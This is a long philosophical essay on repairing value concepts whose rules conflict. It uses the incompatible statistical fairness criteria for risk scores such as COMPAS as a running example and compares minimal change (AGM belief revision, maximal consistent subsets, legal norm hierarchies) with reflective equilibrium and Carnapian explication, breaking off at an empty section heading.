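# Repairing defective value concepts: minimal change or fidelity to purpose

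## Value terms whose rules conflict, and what it means to repair them

People use value terms such as "fair", "liberty" and "responsible" not only to describe actions and institutions but also to judge them and to decide what to do. The users of a value term share rules about when it applies, but sometimes nothing, or nothing in the world as it is, can satisfy all of those rules together. Philosophers disagree about what the users should do then. Some would change the rules only as much as consistency requires. Others would accept a far larger change if it gives a better theory or a word that serves its purpose better. The disagreement matters in practice because courts, lenders and employers now use software to make judgements about people, and researchers test its fairness against formulas that cannot all hold at once.

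### What makes a rule part of a concept

Scharp (2020), in *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts*, calls the rules at issue constitutive principles, because they settle which concept a word expresses. Suppose somebody calls a lottery fair and adds that the organisers rigged it against half the ticket holders. Listeners will wonder whether the speaker means the same thing by "fair" as they do. For Scharp, a principle is constitutive if rejecting it gives others a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the speaker has a different concept in mind.

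Constitutive principles are weaker than definitions in the usual sense. Scharp allows that they can be false, and that a person can reject one and still have the concept. It is therefore safest to define a constitutive principle as a rule that someone must accept, or at least be disposed to accept, to count as using the concept. A philosopher who has argued herself out of such a principle is usually still inclined to accept it, and that inclination is enough for her to count as using the concept.

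Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language, holds that there are no such rules, which would mean that none are inconsistent. Deigan (2022), in *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents*, replies that a concept can conflict with itself even without them. If a word has one condition for being true of a thing and a separate condition for being false of it, nothing guarantees that the two never hold together. This account allows for conflict but leaves open how a community comes to attach such a pair of conditions to a word.

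### Conflict in logic and conflict given the facts

The logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk" in 1960. Its rules let one infer "A tonk B" from any sentence A, as with "or", and infer B from "A tonk B", as with "and". Together, they let one infer any sentence, including a contradiction, from any true sentence. The rules conflict whatever the facts about the world are.

Scharp's own invention, "rable", is true of every table and false of every red thing, so a red table both is and is not a rable. In a world without red tables, the two rules would never conflict. Some real words may work like this. Deigan mentions "boche", an old slur for Germans that the philosopher Michael Dummett used as an example. If the word applies to every German and to nobody who is not barbarous, then it both applies and does not apply to any German who is not barbarous. Unlike the conflict in "tonk",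 this kind can also be removed by changing the facts.

It isn't obvious that a contradiction makes a concept bad. Deigan points out that one could simply accept that some things both are and are not rables. He expects the right theory to count such concepts as defective in themselves, but he calls this a bet and sets practical consequences aside. Those consequences matter more for repair, so here a defective concept is one that fails its users, mainly because its constitutive principles conflict with each other or with known facts. Scharp regards the Newtonian concept of mass as inconsistent, yet an engineer who used general relativity to design a bridge would take far longer and end up with the same bridge. A conflict calls for repair when it gets in the way of something people are trying to do.

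### A defective concept or a false theory

Beliefs that involve a concept can conflict without the concept being defective. People once believed that whales were fish, then gave up that belief and went on talking about whales. There is no comparable belief to give up with "rable", because anyone who denies that a red table is a rable has changed the word's rules.

Scharp distinguishes three things a reformer might do: revise a concept, keeping it but changing its content; replace it with a new concept that does some of its jobs; or replace false beliefs about it, in which case the concept was sound all along. With value terms, it is often hard to tell which of these a reformer is doing. Scharp's main example of an inconsistent concept is truth. He also lists justice, freedom and goodness, but does not work out which of their principles conflict. In one narrow use of "fair", the conflict can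 be shown by arithmetic.

### Three rules for a fair risk score

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates.

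Say that a score flags everyone above some cut-off, and that a true case is a person who does reoffend. Three rules then look like plausible parts of calling the score fair:

- Groups must have equal precision, or positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged people who are true cases.
- Groups must have equal false positive rates (FPR): the share of people who are not true cases but whom the score flags anyway.
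- Groups must have equal false negative rates (FNR): the share of true cases whom the score misses.

Equal precision means that a flag is equally strong evidence about everyone who gets one, while equal error rates mean that people who behave alike are equally likely to be misclassified.

Let p be the base rate, the share of true cases in a group. Out of N people the score rightly flags N × p × (1−FNR) and wrongly flags N × (1−p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to right ones at (1−PPV)/PPV. Put these together, solve for FPR, and the result is Chouldechova's identity:

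FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a score with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people are true cases. The score catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500, so the FPR is 0.20. In the other group, 200 people are true cases. The score catches 160 and wrongly flags 40 of the remaining 800, so the FPR is 0.05. One can equalise a different pair of quantities, and then the remaining one comes apart:

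| Equal in both groups | What differs | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 0.8, FNR 0.2 | FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| PPV 0.8, FPR 0.05 | FNR | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| FPR 0.2, FNR 0.2 | PPV | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Any two of the rules can hold together, but not all three if base rates differ and the score flags some people rightly and some wrongly. A score that never flags anyone wrongly can satisfy all three, because its FPR is zero for every group, and so can a useless score that never flags anyone rightly. In the data from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal FNR would force an FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, since COMPAS also missed fewer of the black defendants who reoffended.

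The conflict resembles "rable" more than "tonk", because it disappears when the base rates are equal. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, examine how an institution could make them equal. If people adjust their behaviour to the penalties and rewards that follow from a classification, the institution can set those stakes so that both groups end up with the same base rate, and then all three rules can hold. But the same classification may then bring a heavier penalty for one group than for the other, which many people would also call unfair. Penn and Patty find a broad range of circumstances in which the institution can avoid unequal penalties, but no general guarantee.

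### Hedden's objection

All of this assumes that fairness requires the three rules, which Hedden (2021) disputes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines that each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, a predictor reports the number on each label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No predictor could do better, and this one does not use the room.

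Room A happens to hold twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds ten with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet in room A the precision is 3/4, the FPR 3/10 and the FNR 1/10, while in room B they are 3/5, 4/10 and 4/10. The predictor violates all three rules, but it is hard to see whom it has treated unfairly. The rates differ only because room B contains more people whose coins are close to even.

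Hedden tests eleven proposed criteria against the example, and only calibration within groups holds. This criterion requires that, in every group, the share of true cases among people with a given score equals that score. Equal precision, one of the ten that fail, also fails beyond his example. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), even scores that equal the true probabilities generally violate it once somebody applies a cut-off. Hedden allows that violating a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness somewhere, for instance that a score relies on group membership, but he denies that the violation is itself unfair.

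If Hedden is right, these rules never made "fair" defective. Researchers had a false theory of what fairness demands of a score, and that theory needs repair rather than the concept. The diagnosis also affects how many rules to give up. Restoring consistency requires giving up only one of the three, but Hedden's example counts against all of them, and would do so even if they had never conflicted.

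A defender of the other diagnosis can reply that constitutive principles can be false, on Scharp's account, so a counterexample does not by itself show that the concept is not defective. But people accept the counterexample easily, which counts against this reply. Someone can learn that the error rates differ between the rooms and still call the predictor fair, without feeling that they are misusing the word. That would be odd if equal error rates were part of what "fair" means.

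Hedden grants that his rooms differ from races, since nobody has suffered oppression for being in room B. He replies that a single fair case that breaks a rule shows that fairness does not require the rule. This is a strong argument against the three rules as requirements for all groups, but it does not address narrower rules about groups with a history of disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several philosophers who think that such a history bears on whether a score is fair. *People are not coins* (2022) defends the related view that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different constraints. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) criticizes even calibration, disputing the popular idea that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. A score that is calibrated for men and women may not be calibrated for the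 many other groups to which the same people belong.

### Four responses, and what a program could do

Some communities may still build the rules into their use of the word. Imagine a court whose judges and staff refuse to call a risk score fair unless it meets all three rules. Once they learn that base rates differ, they can't call any score they could realistically obtain fair, so the word no longer helps them choose between scores and their concept is defective.

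They could make the least change that restores consistency, dropping one rule and keeping the other two, as the philosopher W. V. Quine's maxim of minimum mutilation recommends. They could use the method of reflective equilibrium, adjusting the rules and their judgements about particular scores to each other until they all fit together. They could take the approach of conceptual engineering, asking what they needed the word for and writing new rules to do that job, even if they keep none of the old ones. Or they could leave the conflict alone, on the ground that the three rules express different values and every available score really does fall short of one of them.

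The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls a method mechanical if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, and demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Checking a formula of propositional logic with a truth table is the standard example. For the repair of value terms, a mechanical procedure is a rule that a program could follow from stated inputs with no further judgement about what matters. Choosing the inputs can still involve judgement. If the court supplies weights that rank the three rules, a program can apply them mechanically, but whoever chose the weights made the judgement.

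Once the court has stated a purpose in enough detail, the repair can be mechanical. Suppose the court wants "fair" to guarantee that people who behave alike run the same risk of error. That purpose requires both error rates to be equal, and a program can confirm that this is possible and remove the equal-precision rule. If the court instead wants a flag to be equally strong evidence about anyone, the repair must keep equal precision and drop one of the error-rate rules, but the stated purpose does not yet determine which.

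A program can instantly list the three consistent pairs of rules, each of which gives up exactly one rule, but nothing in the rules or the base rates favours one pair over another. Penn and Patty make a similar complaint about statistical criteria in general, which do not specify whose errors matter or how harm grows with mistakes. They compare the problem to asking a statistician which of the two types of error is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which fairness depends on use. A higher rate of false positives among black inmates seems unfair if a flag keeps people in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services, even though the numbers could be identical in the two prisons. To work out what "fair" was for, a program would need a record of such uses and a rule for inferring a purpose from them without already assuming somebody's view of what matters.

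## Minimal change: give up no more than consistency requires

Quine proposed the maxim of minimum mutilation for scientific theories. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. An observation that conflicts with the web conflicts with many beliefs taken together, so it does not show which is wrong. Someone who believes that all swans are white and then sees what looks like a black one can give up the generalisation, decide that the bird is not a swan, or decide that the light made it look black. Quine thought that people could keep any belief if they changed enough of the others, and that no belief was safe from revision, not even a law of logic.

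Quine therefore needed a way to choose between revisions. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott finds three criteria in Quine's answer: the new system of beliefs should fit the experience, be simple, and disturb the old system as little as possible. The last criterion, minimum mutilation, explains why people almost never revise logic, since a change there would force changes nearly everywhere else. But a larger change could still be preferable if it made the theory much simpler.

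In "On the Nature of Moral Values" (1978), Quine argued that people can test a prediction against the course of nature but can judge an act only by their own moral standards. If so, someone repairing a value term has less evidence to go on than someone repairing a physical theory, and has to rely more on existing commitments.

### The AGM theory of belief change

"Minimum mutilation" remains a metaphor until somebody defines it. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a formal theory in 1985, now called AGM after their initials, which is still the dominant one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). AGM represents a person's beliefs by a belief set, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. Nobody actually believes that much, but the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what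 a person is committed to believing. Three operations change it:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer implies p.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old sentences to keep the result consistent.

Contraction is the hard operation because logic does not settle which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If it turns out to be black, at least one of the four entries has to be removed.

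AGM begins by listing the ways of giving up p that sacrifice nothing unnecessarily. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply p, but would imply it if one added any other member of K. The four entries by themselves have four remainders, each with one entry missing. (The full belief set, with all their consequences, has many more.) A selection function, γ, then picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the contracted set consists of whatever those have in common. If K ⊥ p is the set of all remainders, then:

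K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

This is called partial meet contraction. Picking a single remainder keeps too much, though it might seem closer to Quine's maxim because it loses the least. For any sentence q, a single remainder contains either "p or q" or "p or not q", so a person who goes on to accept that p is false ends up with an opinion about q. A court that revised its views on risk scores this way would also form a view on tomorrow's weather. Keeping only what all the remainders share loses too much, because once the person accepts that p is false, she is left with only that belief and its consequences. The selection function has to avoid both extremes, and AGM leaves open which remainders are best.

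Revision can then be defined in terms of contraction and expansion by the Levi identity, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To accept that the bird is black, one first gives up the belief that it isn't, and then adds the belief that it is.

A ranking of single beliefs can replace the selection function. Gärdenfors calls this ranking epistemic entrenchment, and puts a law of nature above a single observed fact because the law explains a great deal. The ranking must be transitive. No sentence can rank above one that it implies, because anyone who gives up the consequence must give up the premise too. A conjunction ranks exactly as high as its lower-ranked half. Sentences outside K rank at the bottom, and only logical truths rank at the top. If p is not a logical truth, then a belief q survives the removal of p exactly when p < (p ∨ q). When "p or q" outranks p, a person who gives up p would keep "p or q",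 so she could still infer q if she then learned that p was false.

Contraction by entrenchment is equivalent to partial meet contraction in which the selection function follows a transitive preference among remainders. This seems to strongly support the maxim of minimal change, since giving up as little as possible and giving up the least important beliefs turn out to be the same procedure. Rott, however, denies that either idea describes what AGM does.

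### Recovery and belief bases

An operation for removing a sentence p from a belief set K is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies six postulates. Five are fairly modest. The contracted set must contain its own logical consequences, exclude p unless p is a logical truth, contain nothing that was not in K, equal K if p was not in K, and be the same for logically equivalent sentences. The sixth, recovery, expresses the demand for minimal change by requiring that anyone who gives up p and then accepts it again gets back every belief she started with.

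Recovery often fails to match what sensible people do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells him that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would require him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though his only source for that is the novel.

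The problem comes from a belief he never thought about. Because he believed that Cleopatra had a son, his belief set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional does not help imply that she had a child, so every remainder contains it. Once he believes again that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son.

A belief base avoids the problem by listing only the sentences a person holds in their own right. Here the base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". Each implies that she had a child, so giving up that belief means removing both, and adding it back does not restore them. Recovery therefore fails, as it should. A weaker postulate prevents needless losses instead: a sentence may be removed only if some part of the base implies p with it but not without it.

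Two people with the same belief set can also revise it differently if their belief bases differ. Suppose Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They agree about everything, but when both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Two courts could likewise agree on every verdict today and disagree after the same repair, because one holds a rule of fairness in its own right and the other derives it from something else.

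### Maximal consistent subsets and the three fairness rules

Bases are even more useful when the commitments already conflict. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the set of all sentences, which doesn't show which rules a court started with. A base with three conflicting rules still lists those three. Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, worked out how to reason from such a list. The first step is to find its maximal consistent subsets, which are the consistent subsets that would become inconsistent if any other member of the list were added. A sentence is a weak consequence of the list if at least one of these subsets implies it, and an inevitable consequence if all of them do.

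Physicists have long done something similar without the formal apparatus. *Paradeduction in Axiomatic Formal Systems* (De Souza, Costa-Leite and Dias, 2017) gives the example of Bohr's model of the atom. In the model, electrons orbit without losing energy, but the model also uses Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate energy. Physicists calculated with one consistent part of the theory at a time.

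Now take the court from the previous section, and let A, B and C be the rules that a fair score has equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The court treats two things as settled: base rates differ, and some score it could obtain is fair. The maximal subsets consistent with these are the three pairs of rules. (If the court put the belief that some obtainable score is fair on the list with the rules, it would gain a fourth option: keep every rule and call no obtainable score fair.)

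Each rule is a weak consequence, since two of the pairs contain it, so the weak consequences bring the whole conflict back. What all three pairs support is only this:

(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C)

In words, at least two of the rules hold. This is less than the court wanted, but it is enough to decide some cases. Each repair keeps two rules, at least one of which is an error-rate rule. COMPAS breaks both error-rate rules, so it is unfair on all three repairs, and the court could reject it without deciding which rule to drop. A score that breaks only one rule is fair on the repair that drops that rule and unfair on the other two, so the court would have to choose a repair.

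Rescher and Manor consider weak consequences too broad and inevitable ones too narrow. They therefore prefer some maximal subsets to others and accept what follows from all the preferred ones, which anticipates AGM's selection function by fifteen years. Batens (2003) works with five consequence relations in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*. One of them, the more cautious "free" consequence relation, uses only sentences that belong to every maximal subset. No fairness rule belongs to all three pairs, so under this relation the court would lose even the conclusion that at least two rules hold.

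### Ranking the rules of a legal code

AGM grew partly out of work on law. In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) study a legislature that wants to remove a consequence of its legal code. If no single regulation implies the consequence but several together do, there are several remainders, and rejecting the consequence does not determine which of them is now the law.

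In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) describe a case in which one rule makes Brasília the capital of Brazil and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. Suppose the legislature now requires the administration to be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with either old rule alone, but together the old rules require the administration to be in Brasília. Lawyers could drop the first rule, the second, or both. Dropping both is the cautious choice because it keeps only what both smaller repairs would keep, but it leaves Brazil with no legally defined capital.

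Alchourrón and Makinson argue that a judge can settle such cases by ranking regulations, as far as there are reasons to rank them. The judge then compares sets of regulations by their lowest-ranked members. One set is strictly more exposed than another if, for every regulation in the other set, it contains one that ranks lower. Suppose the court ranks equal precision below each of the error-rate rules. Both pairs that include equal precision are then more exposed than the pair of error-rate rules, so the court keeps the error-rate rules. Entrenchment gives the same result. The claim that all three rules hold ranks only as high as equal precision, the lowest of them, so the court keeps the two rules that rank higher.

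The court has made only two comparisons and can defend each separately. Alchourrón and Makinson see this as the method's practical advantage, because a judge can build the ranking gradually instead of choosing between whole codes at once. If all the remainders yield the same verdict, as they do for COMPAS, the judge can leave the choice among them to a later court.

But even a complete ranking doesn't always help. Suppose a park has three by-laws, ranked from lowest to highest: dogs must be on a lead, the park closes at six, and the park closes at eight. The closing times conflict, so there are two remainders, each with the dog rule and one closing time. Both contain the lowest rule, so neither is strictly more exposed, and the method cannot choose between them.

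Legal systems also have standing criteria for resolving conflicts: rules from a higher authority prevail over those from a lower one, later rules over earlier ones, and specific rules over general ones. A program could apply these criteria to some conflicts, but they can give opposite results. Maranhão and colleagues describe an older rule that lets electricity companies use the margins of roads for their lines, and a newer one that lets the operator of a federal road exploit its margins commercially. If the operator wants to charge the electricity company, preferring the later rule favours the operator, while preferring the more specific rule arguably favours the electricity company. People can also dispute which rule is more specific.

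Judges can often make a smaller change than deleting a rule. The same survey gives the example of police who seize a phone under a search order. The order lets them examine property, but they need a separate order to intercept communications, and stored messages seem to count as both. A German court ruled that the messages were not ongoing communication, and a Brazilian court ruled that they were not stored data. In a similar case, *Riley v. California* (2014), the United States Supreme Court instead made an exception to the search power for the digital contents of phones.

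The fairness court could also make an exception by requiring equal precision only between groups with the same base rate, which keeps the rule in force wherever it causes no conflict. This weaker rule follows from the original, so it belongs to the court's belief set, but it is not in a base that lists each of the three rules as a single item. The smallest repair therefore depends on how the base lists the rules.

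### Recent work on changing norms by program

Researchers who build software agents have taken up several of these ideas. In the logic of *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), a norm is a pair consisting of a condition and an obligation. When the norms that apply are jointly inconsistent, one removes just enough of them to restore consistency, in every possible way, and keeps the obligations that follow from every resulting set. These obligations are Rescher and Manor's inevitable consequences, and for the fairness rules they would amount to an obligation to satisfy at least two.

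*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) resolves conflicts between norms by their scope and timing. In its example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The later, narrower permission becomes an exception, and the rest of the prohibition stands. If she had instead first told the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later forbidden it to share her medical records, the later, broader prohibition would override the earlier instruction, and the agent could no longer tell the children.

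Olson and colleagues prove that their rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible. This consistency doesn't guarantee that the agent does what Karli wants. She may have meant her children to remain an exception but not thought to say so, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the norms a person states are only a guide to the ones she believes in.

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents a method for deciding which norms to keep, modify or remove before the agent is deployed, so the agent has no conflicts to resolve while it runs. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports a proof that minimal norm revision is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. This hardly matters with three rules, but it can matter for a legal code with thousands.

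*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) allows a system of norms to be repaired only by taking something away. Because an empty system trivially passes its test of alignment, the paper also requires a repair to preserve a set of goals, which the designer has to supply. Maximal consistent subsets are never needlessly empty, but they can still lose the one rule that served the designer's goal.

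### Lewis's imperfect deservers

The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar idea by asking what words refer to. In "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), he proposed defining a term by collecting the platitudes that everyone accepts about it and letting the term refer to whatever makes them all true. Since a few platitudes may be false, he preferred a looser version, in which the term refers to whatever satisfies most of them. Formally, this version joins every combination that contains most of the platitudes with "or". If the platitudes are the three fairness rules, "most" means at least two, and the result is exactly the sentence that all three maximal subsets support.

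Lewis later applied the idea to value itself. J. L. Mackie had argued that there are no values, because nothing could meet the conditions people place on them. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), Lewis replied that this may be right strictly speaking, but that we can speak loosely and give the name "value" to something that deserves it imperfectly. Similarly, a strict speaker would say that no obtainable risk score is fair, while a loose speaker would use the word for the score that comes closest. Lewis thought the choice between speaking strictly and loosely was mainly a matter of temperament.

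Unlike AGM, Lewis's proposal does not require anybody to change their rules. "Fair" may have referred all along to something that satisfies those rules imperfectly, so people can discover what they were talking about without reforming the word. This suits the conservative, because it makes most earlier uses of the word true. But it works best when one candidate fits the rules clearly better than the others. If three scores each break a different rule, they fit the word equally well unless some rules count for more than others, and then somebody has to decide how much each rule counts.

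### Why be conservative about values?

Gärdenfors defends minimal change of belief by pointing out that information takes effort to acquire, so nobody should lose it unnecessarily. A parallel argument applies to values. People often follow a rule for good reasons that they can't state, and a reformer who keeps only the rules with a stated justification will lose some of those reasons.

J. L. Austin made the best case for minimal change in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), an essay about the words people use to deny or reduce responsibility. He argued that ordinary language contains the distinctions that many generations have found worth drawing. In his example, a man who means to shoot his own donkey can kill his neighbour's by mistake, because he confuses the two animals, or by accident, because his own moves just as he fires. Most speakers can feel the difference, though few could define it.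 A theorist who merged the two excuses to get a tidier concept of responsibility would lose a distinction that matters when people assign blame. But Austin also warned that error and superstition can survive in ordinary language for a long time. The age of a rule is therefore some evidence that it is useful, but weak evidence if the people it harmed had no say in keeping it.

Small changes are also easier to check. If the court drops equal precision and changes nothing else, verdicts change only for scores that satisfy both error-rate rules but fail on precision. These scores go from unfair to fair, and none go from fair to unfair. The judges can look at a few of them and decide whether they are content to call them fair. If they aren't, they can restore the rule and try dropping another. A wholly new definition of "fair" could change verdicts in both directions and in cases nobody had thought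 to examine.

The most politically forceful argument for the maxim is that it leaves a repairer little room to impose his own values. A consultant whom the court hires to repair "fair" may think that a score should flag the same share of every group. Under minimal change he can't add that rule to the concept, because it is not among the court's rules. He can only recommend one of the three pairs, and the court can see which rule he proposes to drop. He still has some influence, because Alchourrón and Makinson prove that, if no ranking exists beforehand, there is a ranking that selects each remainder. A consultant who controls the ranking can therefore get whichever of the three pairs he likes. The protection is much stronger if the court settles the ranking before anyone knows which repair it will select.

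The same restraint is a drawback when a concept is consistent but bad. People once spoke of "universal suffrage" where only men could vote. If everyone had agreed that "universal" meant all adult men, the concept would have contained no contradiction, and the maxim would have given no reason to change it. A defender of the maxim can answer that this rule would eventually conflict with its users' other beliefs, such as the belief that people subject to a law should have a say in making it. That may be so, but the concept would be repaired only after somebody noticed the conflict and pressed the point.

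## Reflective equilibrium: adjust judgements and principles to each other

A concept can be free of contradiction and still need repair, like the "universal suffrage" that left out women. Reflective equilibrium allows for this. People who use the method compare their judgements with general principles, change whichever they are less willing to keep, and continue until the two fit together. The name covers both this process and the state it aims at, in which the principles explain the judgements as well as being consistent with them.

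### From rules of inference to principles of justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the process in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), before it had a name. He argued that rules of logic and particular inferences justify each other. People change a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are determined to keep.

Classical logic, for instance, lets us add a condition to any true "if" sentence. From "if Ann adds sugar, the tea will taste fine", we can infer "if Ann adds sugar and diesel oil, the tea will taste fine". Most people would reject that inference. A logician can restrict the rule to fit their judgement, or keep the rule because it belongs to a simple theory that handles most other inferences well.

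John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name. He started from judgements people make confidently, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and looked for principles to account for them. He left out judgements people make hesitantly or when they are upset. Since people also hold some general beliefs firmly, later writers often speak of commitments instead of judgements. A commitment is anything a person accepts about the subject, whether general or particular. A theory is the set of principles she uses to systematise her commitments.

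Unlike minimal change, reflective equilibrium requires further work after the contradiction is gone. Suppose the judges of the court with three fairness rules hear Hedden's example of the coins and the two rooms, and agree that the predictor is fair although it breaks every rule. Minimal change requires them only to give up the rules. Judges seeking reflective equilibrium would also ask what makes the predictor fair. Calibration within groups might explain it, so they could adopt that as a principle and see what it implies about COMPAS and other scores. If one of those implications seemed wrong to them, they would have to change either the principle or their judgement about that case.

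### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished two versions of the method. A narrow equilibrium involves only a person's judgements about a subject and the principles that systematise them. A wide equilibrium must also fit her background theories, such as her beliefs about psychology, probability or how societies work.

Many people commit the gambler's fallacy of thinking that a roulette wheel is more likely to come up red after a run of black. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, discuss the objection that such people could reach equilibrium by adopting a rule that permits this inference, since the rule and their judgements would then agree perfectly. That would be enough for a narrow equilibrium, but anyone who accepts probability theory would have to give up the rule to reach a wide one.

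Facts can unsettle moral principles in a similar way. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), an introduction to twelve papers in the journal *Synthese*, describes a legal example from one of them, by Manuel Cordes. British law long had a strict principle against trying a person twice for the same offence. When DNA testing made it possible to prove guilt after an acquittal, the principle clashed with what people thought should happen in such cases, and the law gave up its strict form. The law changed because of a new belief about evidence, not because anyone had found a contradiction between this principle and other principles of justice.

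### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap had meanwhile worked on repairing single concepts. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of a fish with one that Carnap called "piscis", which covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water. One could say that people simply lost a false belief about whales, but for Carnap the zoologists had adopted a new concept, because the old one really did cover whales. He judged a new concept by four criteria:

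- Similarity: people can use it in place of the old concept in the contexts that matter.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use, and these rules do not conflict.
- Fruitfulness: it allows people to state many laws or other generalisations.
- Simplicity: its rules, and the laws in which it appears, are simple.

The criteria can conflict. Excluding whales from the concept of fish made it less similar to the old concept but much more fruitful, since whales share few biological traits with trout. Carnap did not say how much similarity a given gain in fruitfulness is worth. He thought this depends on what the new concept is for. Under minimal change, the new concept must be as similar to the old one as consistency permits, and the other criteria don't count.

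Carnap described explication as first clarifying the old concept and then defining the new one, usually for one concept at a time. But attempting a definition often reveals an unnoticed ambiguity, and the author has to start again. A definition also uses other concepts, which may themselves need repair. Goodman's method of adjusting judgements and principles to each other handles these problems better, because it can return to any step and revise a whole theory. He regarded this adjustment as a form of definition, in which usage shapes the definition and the definition then guides further usage.

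### Theories and concepts repaired together

In *Re-engineering contested concepts*, Brun (2022) combines reflective equilibrium with explication. A person's initial commitments show how she uses a word such as "democracy". Once she has adjusted them to a theory, her new commitments and the theory determine different rules for using the word. The new concept is an explication of the old one, and she has repaired the old concept while building the theory.

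Brun adds two constraints, without which somebody could reach equilibrium by choosing any theory at all and adopting whatever it implies. One is that the final commitments must respect the initial ones, so she must be able to explain why she gave up those she did. A theory on which a society is democratic whenever its rulers decide in the people's best interest fails this test. It may describe good government, but it drops the firm commitment that the people take some part in decisions. Like Carnap's similarity requirement, this constraint keeps the theory on its subject. It is not meant to answer P. F. Strawson's more sweeping objection to Carnap, that replacing a concept always changes the subject.

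The other trivial equilibrium comes from deleting the inconsistencies from one's commitments and calling whatever remains a theory. Brun excludes it by requiring the theory to have virtues such as simplicity, explanatory power and broad application. A maximal consistent subset is more or less what remains after such deletions, so on his account minimal change aims for a trivial equilibrium, and the work of building a theory with those virtues is still to be done.

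Brun also uses this to explain arguments over justice. Rawls had suggested that people with rival views of justice share one concept, on which institutions are just if they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. The rivals then disagree only about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. But some of Rawls's critics rejected this concept, and philosophers who write about freedom disagree even about freedom's basic structure. Brun therefore looks for common ground at the start of the inquiry. Two people can have a genuine dispute about justice if each can predict how the other will use the word in most simple, ordinary cases, even if they end up with different concepts.

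This result is attractive for a value term because it means two repairs of "fair" can compete without the dispute being merely verbal. But it doesn't determine which repair is better. Brun holds that a proposed concept is adequate relative to an objective, and that people with different objectives may reasonably propose different concepts. Rawls, for instance, wanted principles for the basic institutions of an ideal society, and somebody who wants to know how a court should treat risk scores might need different ones.

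### A model that a computer can run

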